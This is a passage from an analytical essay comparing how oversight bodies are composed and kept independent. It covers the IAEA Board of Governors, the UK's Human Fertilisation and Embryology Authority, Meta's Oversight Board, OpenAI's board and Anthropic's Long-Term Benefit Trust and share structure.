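Designated members have since fallen from 57% of the Board to 37%, because nearly all the added seats were elected. But designated seats have been easier to create when a powerful state wanted one. In 1984 the Board agreed without discussion to add a seat for China, after seven years of arguing without result over a few more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. An amendment adopted in 1999 would enlarge the Board to 43, with 18 designated members. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, or 120, but only 68 had accepted it by 2025, so the present members keep their advantage for now.

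As with the ILO's quotas, a state needs to belong to a group to stand for an elected seat, and no area group has to admit anyone. Mayhew counts 12 states that still belong to no area group and so can't stand. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join one for three decades before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

### South Africa loses its seat

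South Africa helped negotiate the agency's creation, and *Into the Cold War* attributes the country's place in those talks to its natural resources. South Africa then held the designated seat for Africa. In 1961 and 1962 the General Conference elected no African state, and the Board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without votes.

In June 1977 the outgoing Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa, although South Africa was still the continent's most advanced nuclear state. It mined uranium and had built a plant to enrich it. According to an article on South Africa's bomb reproduced on the website France Génocide Tutsi, the country lost its seat for political reasons. Most governments objected to apartheid, and many suspected South Africa of wanting nuclear weapons.

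Egypt already had an elected seat that ran until 1978, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976). Egypt's move to the designated seat apparently freed the elected one a year early, since the General Conference elected Senegal to the same kind of seat in September 1977.

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", so the designated states hold their seats only as long as a majority of the outgoing Board keeps choosing them. In 1956 Egypt argued that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it, but Egypt itself faced no such requirement in 1977. In the 1990s an expert group won fair support for a list of designation criteria but couldn't agree on how much weight to give each one. Gabrielle Hecht, who has studied South Africa's role in the agency's early years, argues that the agency never separated technology from politics in practice.

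The change ended the embarrassment of having South Africa on a board that supervised other countries' nuclear material while it kept its own enrichment plant closed to inspectors. But losing the seat didn't make South Africa open the plant, and it went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled. It returned to the Board after apartheid ended.

### Who judged Iran

The agency's inspectors, not the Board, measure nuclear material, take samples and install cameras and seals. They work for the Director General, whom the Board appoints with the General Conference's approval, and he reports what they found or couldn't check. The Board then decides whether a country has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Governments on the Board may not give the inspectors orders. But a country under inspection can refuse particular inspectors,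 and in 2023 Iran excluded several of the most experienced.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. A year later the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand information about Iran's enriched uranium, according to Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026).

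On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure. The Security Council imposed sanctions when the Board reported Iran in 2006.

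Russia and China, which both hold designated seats, voted against the resolution, so the designated states didn't vote as a bloc. At most 11 of the 23 votes in favour came from designated members, and at least 12 came from elected ones. Only one elected state voted against, and abstentions don't count, so the resolution would have passed even if no designated member had voted. The advanced states had more influence over the text itself, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed.

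### Can nuclear powers judge other countries?

Three of those four sponsors have nuclear weapons, and one, the United States, had bombed the sites it wanted Iran to open. The Board's rules didn't require the United States to abstain. *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times' account of the June vote, reports that Iran's foreign minister blamed Washington for the crisis and asked Board members not to let the agency become Washington's political instrument.

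Iran has objected to the seats themselves since 2015. It argues that the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states puts the General Conference under a body most countries can't join. The United States replied that the 1999 amendment was the right way to change the Board.

The description is fair, because the outgoing Board fills the designated seats on the next one, and nearly all the countries holding them stay. But the worst inequality between nuclear powers and other countries comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so taking away the nuclear powers' seats on the Board wouldn't change it. The treaty makes countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five powers it recognises as having weapons decide which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

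Defenders of designation reply that the agency couldn't work without these states. The original version of this argument is much weaker now, because the agency never became the major supplier of nuclear material that Eisenhower imagined. But the advanced states still provide much of the money, laboratories and technical knowledge behind the inspections, and the Security Council's permanent members control what happens after the Board reports a country. If every seat were elected under the present rules, the United States and Russia would each have to leave after two years. A government off the Board might lose interest in paying for the agency, or take its disputes elsewhere.

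That justifies letting the nuclear powers serve continuously, which the agency could also allow by dropping the ban on consecutive terms. Developing countries proposed dropping the ban in 1977, and the United States and Canada opposed the proposal. The nuclear powers have good reason to prefer designation, because other states could refuse to re-elect them.

### A lay majority for embryo research

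The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend how the law should treat fertility treatment and embryo research. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority with a significant share of places for doctors and scientists. But the committee didn't think the authority's work was mainly medical or scientific. Members would have to protect the public interest on questions such as how long a laboratory may keep an embryo alive, and the public wouldn't trust them if one interest group seemed to be in control. The committee therefore recommended a lay chair and a substantial number of lay members.

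Parliament took six years to act. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran their own licensing scheme, which had a lay chair but no legal power.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) and required a lay majority, where Warnock had called for substantial lay representation. The health secretary appoints every member. The chair and deputy chair must never have been registered doctors, worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or helped to commission or fund research on them. People with any of these backgrounds must make up at least one-third but fewer than half of the other members.

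On an authority of 14, this means four or five professionals and nine or ten lay members. Five professionals voting together would need three lay members to reach a majority. The law counts past work as well as present work, as the cap on accountants at the PCAOB does, so a retired fertility doctor can't take a lay place. The UK government's *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants* says professionals may not apply for one. *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to the Human Tissue Act 2004, sets a slightly looser rule for the regulator of human organs and tissue, requiring only that at least half its members have never had a professional interest in the work.

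Clinics pay most of the costs of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) through fees, but the health secretary, not the clinics, sets members' pay with the Treasury's approval. The law also protects the HFEA from pressure by making it a crime to create an embryo outside the body without a licence, so a clinic gains nothing if the members can't agree whether to grant one.

### The decision on mitochondrial donation

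Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in those genes can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Doctors at Newcastle developed a way to move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondrial genes to her own children.

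The HFEA asked a panel of scientists to review the method several times from 2011 onwards. It also consulted the public. Most people who answered its open questionnaire opposed the treatment, but people in a representative survey and discussion groups were more favourable. The HFEA advised ministers that there was general support. Parliament legalised the treatment in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the House of Commons.

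Even then the HFEA waited for more evidence. In December 2016, after another review by the panel, it agreed to cautious use. It licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017 but required separate approval for each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle doctors reported that eight babies had been born, all healthy at birth. Tests found low levels of the mothers' faulty mitochondria in some of them, and it is too early to know whether the children will stay healthy as adults.

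The decision is evidence against a common fear about lay majorities, that people who don't understand a technology will refuse it. These members approved a treatment that no other country had licensed in this way. They moved more slowly than Parliament's vote required, so some patients waited longer, but the scientists had more time to look for problems.

The case is weaker evidence that the lay majority improved the outcome. The members relied on an expert panel, and a board of doctors might have followed the same advice. Parliament had also settled the main ethical question before the HFEA licensed anyone. The clearest benefit of the lay majority, which Warnock had foreseen, was that opponents couldn't dismiss the licence as a decision fertility doctors had made for themselves.

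### Complaints about the HFEA

Clinics have complained that the HFEA controls them too much. Robert Winston, one of Britain's best-known fertility doctors, called for it to be abolished. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the HFEA had unlawfully obtained warrants to search clinics run by another prominent doctor, Mohamed Taranissi.

Some patients have also found the HFEA too rigid. In 1996 it refused to let Diane Blood use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he hadn't consented in writing. After the Court of Appeal told it to reconsider, it let her take the sperm to Belgium for treatment. Other patients think there is too little control over clinics that sell expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The HFEA rates these extras but has limited power to stop clinics from selling them and no power over their prices.

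Opponents of embryo research think the HFEA is too permissive. When it agreed that parents could choose an embryo whose tissue would match a sick child's, Josephine Quintavalle sued on behalf of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics. The House of Lords ruled for the HFEA in 2005. Critics also thought the HFEA had given too little weight to the hostile answers in its mitochondrial consultation.

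Doctors' complaints about strict rules are hard to reconcile with capture by doctors. But the opponents are right that the law reserves no place for anyone who objects to the research. Lay members are defined by their careers, not their opinions, so a minister who wants to encourage medical research can fill every lay place with people who agree.

Governments have twice dropped plans to abolish the HFEA as a separate body, first a plan to merge it with the Human Tissue Authority and then a 2010 plan to give its work to other regulators. The 2008 reform made little change to its membership rules, though it barred people with certain criminal convictions or bankruptcy orders, according to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 Explanatory Notes*. In 2023 the HFEA asked for a new law with wider powers to penalise clinics, but its *Standing orders* (2026) are still based on the amended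 1990 Act.

### Seats by right and places for experts

The two boards give the users of a technology very different holds over their members.

| | IAEA Board | HFEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which users have a place? | The outgoing Board designates 13 states | The health secretary |
| Who picks the person? | The state | The health secretary |
| Who can remove her? | The state, at any time | The health secretary, on limited grounds such as unfitness |
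| Who pays her? | The state | The HFEA, at a rate the health secretary sets |
| What share do users have? | 13 of 35, besides any who win election | At least a third but fewer than half, not counting the chair and deputy |
| What if the board doesn't decide? | The country isn't reported to the Security Council | The clinic gets no licence |

The American governor on the IAEA board votes as the US government tells her. A fertility doctor on the HFEA may share her colleagues' outlook, but no clinic can instruct or recall her. The HFEA therefore gets much of the knowledge that defenders of industry seats want, while its members are less bound to the industry than critics of such seats fear. But it depends more on the health secretary, who could choose both the experts and the lay majority to make the authority compliant.

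The IAEA's founders couldn't simply have used the British method. Nobody could compel the United States or the Soviet Union to join, supply or fund the agency, so both could insist on seats. British clinics had no comparable power because Parliament had made a licence compulsory. They had to obey the HFEA or stop work, whether or not they liked its members.

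## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to be overseen, unlike Britain's fertility clinics. It set up the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who judge whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up. They also advise Meta on its rules.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the Board in 2018 as a kind of supreme court for Facebook. The company was in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data and many people blamed the company for helping to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the Board, told Frazier and Klonick on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026) that the Board began in crisis rather than idealism.

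### Who chooses the members

Under the charter that Facebook published in 2019, the company picked the co-chairs, and the company and the co-chairs together picked the other original members. Facebook also set up a trust to hold the Board's money. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members.

One of the Board's founding members acknowledges in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that Meta chose many of the first group, but says the Board now recruits its own members. Yoshino, who joined later, went through so many interviews that he finally refused to do any more.

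Members serve three-year terms, which the trustees can renew twice. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. According to Meta's *Oversight Board facts*, the company can't fire members, and its current and former employees can't serve on the board. This ban on employees is stricter than FINRA's rule for public governors.

Meta therefore has no direct say over today's members, but it still has a right to appoint the trustees, who decide whether to renew them. Trustees who wanted to please the company could refuse to renew its harshest critics. There is no public sign that they have, and the trustees are not obvious company loyalists. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School among them. Their chair, Stephen Neal, also sat on the board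 of Nvidia, which sells AI chips to Meta. This conflict is remote because trustees don't decide cases, but it would be closer if the Board began to oversee AI companies, as it hopes to.

Meta's original choice of members may also have a lasting effect, because members who share its outlook may recruit people like themselves. The founding member writes that everyone on the Board cherishes freedom of expression, which suits a company that makes its money from what people post. But a shared outlook hasn't settled every case, since the members have also made Meta take down posts it wanted to keep.

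The founding member would like fewer lawyers on the Board and more people from outside North America and Europe. By July 2026 the Board had 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026), half the number envisaged in the charter.

### A trust with one contributor

All the trust's money comes from Meta, which had contributed more than $200 million by April 2025, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can stop adding more.

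In 2024 Meta promised the Board at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026 the news site Platformer reported that the company was considering ending its support (Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*). Then in late May the Board announced another $13 million from Meta, less than half of what the company had promised for a single year, to keep the Board running through 2028 (CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*).

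The trust protects members from punishment for one ruling, but Meta can still decline to add money if it loses interest in the Board or patience with it. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with Meta as the money runs down. The PCAOB avoids this problem because it is funded by a compulsory fee.

The founding member doesn't think the arrangement has compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer an industry-wide fund. Yoshino said that if the Board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder.

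### Binding rulings and optional advice

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta's decision stands in the rest. The Board decides a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, and a decision can take months, according to *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, an Engadget report from April 2026.

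Meta has promised to carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) quoted the chief executive as saying that the Board's decisions would bind the company even if he disagreed. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, objects that the rulings technically bind no one and that the Board exists only as long as Meta wants it to. The article is right about the law, since the Board's authority rests on Meta's promise, but Yoshino says that Meta has never broken that promise.

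The hardest test he describes came in 2023. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had threatened his opponents in a video, and Meta had left it up. The Board's members thought he was inciting violence and ordered the company to remove it, although they feared that he might block Facebook in Cambodia or shut down the country's internet. Meta removed the video but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's account. Recommendations aren't binding, and Meta only has to answer them publicly.

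Meta also controls much of what reaches the Board. It decides which kinds of decision users can appeal. The Board can attach recommendations to any case it decides, but it gives a formal opinion on a broad policy question only if Meta asks for one. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the Board's co-chair, announced the new money and welcomed Meta's renewed commitment to refer difficult cases and consult the Board on policy. The Board depends on this commitment because it lacks a regulator's legal powers.

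### What the rulings show about independence

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. In 2021, its first full year of decisions, the Board overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases.

The rate at which the Board overturns Meta is weak evidence of independence because the Board picks its own cases. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who watched the Board's creation from inside the company, told Yoshino that many of the decisions it reviews are simple errors that Meta is happy to reverse. Yoshino agreed that a lot of them were "knuckleheaded things" that had slipped through. Even a captured board could overturn Meta most of the time if it chose cases like these.

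The Hun Sen ruling is better evidence, because Meta had defended its decision and stood to lose its users in Cambodia. The Board's 2021 ruling on Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol, is also better evidence. The Board agreed that Trump had broken Facebook's rules but found that those rules did not allow an indefinite suspension. In response, Meta changed the suspension to two years.

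The Board calculates that Meta has adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations in whole or in part. The figure doesn't separate major reforms from small clarifications, or exclude changes that Meta would have made anyway.

Some of the changes did matter. Yoshino credits the Board with getting Meta to label manipulated media. Thubron reports in *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* that, after further criticism, Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with the broader "AI info", which people complained was vague. The Board has since complained that labelling still depends too much on users admitting they used AI.

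Before Yoshino joined the Board, he kept asking whether its decisions were binding. He now thinks its recommendations have had more effect than its decisions, because they deal with the causes of Meta's mistakes. Klonick was also surprised by how much the recommendations mattered. Senior people at Meta who used to oppose the Board have told her they now value it. She thinks the Board does a lot of the policy team's hardest thinking. That is a good reason for Meta to keep the Board, but it also suggests that the Board's advice has rarely threatened what the company cares about most.

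### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful posts about immigrants and LGBT people. He reportedly consulted only a handful of people at the company, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. Meta didn't consult the Board, and one of its co-chairs called the changes a surprise.

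The next month a coalition of more than 250 organisations and advocates urged the members to resign together. Nine of the 11 members of an AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, had done so in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations effectively ended that board. A mass resignation from Meta's Board would have embarrassed the company, but users would have lost their binding appeals.

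The members stayed, and in April they ruled on several posts that raised questions about the new policy. The Daily Wire's *Meta Oversight Board Fumes As Facebook Ends Censorship Initiatives* reports that they let Meta keep up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered it to remove others that contained racist slurs. They also made 17 recommendations and complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", without showing whether it had considered their effect on human rights. Meta welcomed the rulings in favour of leaving posts up and did not comment on those ordering removals.

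The Board could make Meta remove individual posts, but it couldn't bring back the old rules or the fact-checkers. Meta replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. Meta publishes the ones that people with opposing views rate as helpful. Only about 900 notes appeared in the system's first six months in the United States. Over the same period in the European Union, fact-checkers' work let Meta label about 35 million Facebook posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a single fact-check can lead to labels on many posts, but the gap is still very large.

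The Board did get to advise on Meta's plan to extend Community Notes abroad. In 2026 it warned that the system was slow and open to manipulation, and said Meta should not introduce it in certain countries. According to the German report *Meta* (2026), the Board also saw benefits for free expression. In September Meta announced a trial in 16 Latin American countries.

### Capture or a narrow remit?

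A board may fail to restrain a company because its members favour the company or because they have too little power over it. New members would help only in the first case.

The Board seems to have lacked power in January 2025. Its members criticised the changes in public, but Meta had never given them a say in the decision. Critics had seen this problem before the Board heard its first case. In July 2020, Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) called on the American members to resign unless they got the power to deal quickly with voter suppression and climate denial on Facebook.

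The rulings of April 2025 don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The bathroom rulings favoured Meta, but the rulings on racist slurs went against it, and a member who cared about free speech could have supported the bathroom rulings without considering Meta's interests. The threat to the Board's funding in 2026 gave members a motive to be gentler with Meta.

But in October 2026, the board's co-chairs criticised Meta for "recurrent enforcement failures" in a statement (Oversight Board, 2026), as The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reported. Meta had temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, the movement behind nationwide protests against President Trump, just before the protests. In Brazil, technical restrictions had affected President Lula da Silva's accounts shortly before an election. Meta apologised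 for the No Kings mistake, blamed automated systems, and denied favouring either candidate in Brazil.

Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove it was treating the two candidates equally. It also doubled Meta's daily fine for disobeying an order about political content, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The Board can't fine Meta or set it such a deadline. It could only publish its criticism and repeat its call for fewer mistakes around elections.

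A weak board could do harm if it made governments less willing to regulate. Before joining, Yoshino worried that he would be a "heat shield" for Meta, but he says he has seen no evidence that the Board has delayed regulation, such as the EU's law on online platforms. That law passed, which supports him, though nobody knows what other governments would have done without the Board.

### Advice for AI companies

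Yoshino and his colleague Ronaldo Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies. In their July 2026 article they recommend that each body control its own membership and have irrevocable funding. Members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The body should publish reasons for its decisions. Some decisions would bind the company, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest. They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board takes such standards from international human rights law, which it applies alongside Meta's own rules.

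These are sensible protections against capture, but Meta's Board already had most of them in January 2025, and Meta ignored it anyway. Members who are secure in their posts can't do much about a decision that never reaches them. Yoshino and Lemos do call for a duty to act and a defined remit that can adapt to new problems. That could solve this problem if it required a company to consult the body before changing a major policy or releasing a model, but they don't specify this. The founding member who wrote in Just Security comes closer, proposing that an AI oversight body have the mandate and resources to anticipate risks, not just rule on individual cases after the harm is done.

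Timing matters more for AI than for social media. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later, though the user has lost time. If a board objects to a dangerous AI model months after its release, people may already have used the model to do serious damage. A board would therefore need to judge new models before their release, and the company would have to wait for its decision. As Kevin Frazier pointed out to Yoshino, the board's members would also need far more technical knowledge than it takes to recognise a hateful post.

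Letting the Oversight Board choose its own members protects it from Meta but leaves it answerable to nobody else. Iran makes a similar complaint about the designated seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which the outgoing Board fills. Meta's users and the wider public have even less influence over the Oversight Board than most countries have over the IAEA's Board, because they elect none of its members. Open, documented nominations from around the world, which the founding member suggested, would help a little, but the existing members would still make the final choice.

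The Board's members also have a stake in their advice. They have long wanted to work with companies besides Meta, which would bring in new money and make the Board less dependent on a company that has considered abandoning it. When the Board published a study in July 2026 of how ten AI models handled political criticism, no AI company had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Meta had so far declined to let the Board work for other companies (GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*).

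In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026), another member, drew on her time on the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. On 1 October the Board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). None of this makes the advice wrong, and few other people have tried to oversee a technology company under an arrangement like this. Yoshino has also been frank about the arrangement's failures. He asked other companies to join, and one after another refused. He thinks they saw the Board as under Meta's control, and they could read its published opinions without paying for them. He concluded that a shared body would need several companies to fund it from the start.

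### Google's council of 2019

In an earlier attempt to get outside advice on AI, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Google alone chose the eight members, who could only advise the company.

Many people objected to two members of Google's council, Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James. Gibbens ran a drone company. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and her views on transgender rights and immigration angered Google's staff. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal. Google shut down the council about a week after announcing it.

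Google's council closed too soon to show whether its members would have favoured the company. Critics objected to the people Google had appointed, and because Google had chosen every member itself, there were no independent selectors to defend the choices. Google could also close the council freely, because the members had no independent funding or protected terms. When Meta considered abandoning the Oversight Board in 2026, it could have stopped paying into the Board's trust, but the Board would have kept the money already there.

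## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation

Meta's Oversight Board can overturn some of the company's decisions, but it has no say in who runs the company. Two leading AI developers gave their overseers more power. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust can choose most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation chooses all of them. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so choosing them could matter much more than ruling on individual decisions. But if the company chooses the trustees or the foundation's board, they may be no more independent than its managers.

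### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control when OpenAI created a business arm in 2019 to raise money. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped design this structure to protect the development of powerful AI from commercial pressure. The directors also chose their own successors, so investors couldn't vote them out.

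On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. It gave employees and investors almost no warning and little explanation. Microsoft, the main investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them held equity in the company, and the crisis put its value of more than $80 billion at risk. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

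Nobody had overruled the board, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote on it. But a board has little practical power to dismiss a chief executive if most of the employees would leave with him. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff.

The directors might have done better with a stronger public case. They never explained in detail what Altman had done, and a law firm later found that they had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if directors stopped a model after alarming test results. Some employees who backed Altman might then support the board, although they would still have money at stake.

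Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The trust can't do so directly, but it was due to choose a majority of the directors, and a majority can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible.

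### Who chooses Anthropic's trustees

Most companies' directors answer only to shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit.

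But being allowed to consider the public doesn't give directors much reason to do so. Anthropic therefore announced a trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could elect was to grow over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years. Class T shares carry no right to profits, so the trust doesn't gain financially when Anthropic does.

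Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, whereas Meta still appoints the trustees behind its Oversight Board. Anthropic's trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing anyone, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped design the trust. The company can recommend people or object to them, but the trustees don't have to agree. On paper, this gives Anthropic less influence over new trustees than a nomination right would.

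Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers explain that this makes them answer to their peers often. It also means a trustee who disagrees with the others can lose her place within months, without anyone having to show she did anything wrong. Members of Meta's Oversight Board are more secure because they serve three-year terms.

By July 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five original trustees left. The other three trustees were then Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve (Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*).

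Cuéllar had become a trustee only in January, and he later stepped down to join Anthropic as an employee. Trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but that rule doesn't stop them from taking a job there afterwards. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company in the hope of a job, but this is hard to judge from the outside, as it was with the telecommunications commissioner who left for Comcast.

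The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. The company must notify them before certain actions that could significantly change its business. It can withhold information to protect customers' confidentiality, or if the effort of providing it would be clearly unreasonable compared with the benefit to the trust. These exceptions are ordinary, but the company first decides whether they apply.

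### The directors the trust appointed

Under Anthropic's original plan, written into investment documents in 2021, an earlier version of the trust would elect its first director in 2023. In December 2023 the trust had the right to fill one of the board's five seats, but it did not announce its first choice, Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, until May 2024. It appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

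Anthropic deliberately made the schedule gradual, saying it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. That explains why the trust started with only one seat, but not why that seat took so long to fill. Delay favours the people who already have seats, and until Kreps joined the board, the trust had chosen none of its directors.

When Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board in 2026, the other directors were Kreps, Hastings, the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, who works for an investor in the company. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was also a director by October. If nobody has left, the board has seven members. The Amodeis run the company and Razavi works for an investor, so the trust would have a majority only if it controls all four other seats.

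None of the four directors works for Anthropic, and Hastings is the board's lead independent director. But three of them have run large companies, and Liddell was once Microsoft's chief financial officer. They may know how to question managers but not want to slow the company down. The trust can choose directors who care more about safety than ordinary shareholders do, but nothing requires it to choose people with technical knowledge of AI.

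### How shareholders can override the trust

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe and says the required majority rises as the trust gains power. It defends the arrangement by saying that few people get something like this right on the first try.

The failsafe protects the company from trustees who behave recklessly, but it also lets shareholders remove trustees who do their job. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable model, the shareholders would bear the cost and could vote to weaken the trust. A high threshold makes that harder. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold before November 2025 at 75% of certain voting shares, but also describes another route involving majorities of the founders' and investors' shares. If the founders and investors agreed,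 they might therefore have been able to weaken the trust without reaching 75%.

In 2024 a forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the public could not check how strong these protections were. It counted only three public sources of information on the trust, and Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it. The post raised the possibility that anyone who read the agreement would immediately see that the trust had no real power, but it did not claim to have proved this.

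That was a fair complaint, because the number of directors the trust can elect means little if readers can't tell how easily shareholders could take that right away. Anthropic had also said in its announcement that it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others, which is hard to reconcile with treating the trust as a reason for the public to have confidence in the company.

The post also quoted the lawyers' account of who can enforce the trust, but left open what that account meant. Trusts of this kind have a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so nobody automatically has the right to sue if the trustees neglect that purpose. The agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They are the most likely to complain that the trustees are too cautious, and nobody has the right to sue on the public's behalf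 if the trustees are not cautious enough.

### What Anthropic changed for its share offering

Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and filed publicly in October to sell shares on Nasdaq. A public offering could have given thousands of investors with no interest in the trust's purpose power over it. Anthropic reduced that danger by giving its founders most of the shareholders' votes.

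According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus creates five classes of shares, three of which matter most for control.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
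| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the single Class F vote, so, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of them can control it. The Class A shareholders can't win an election against them even if they vote unanimously.

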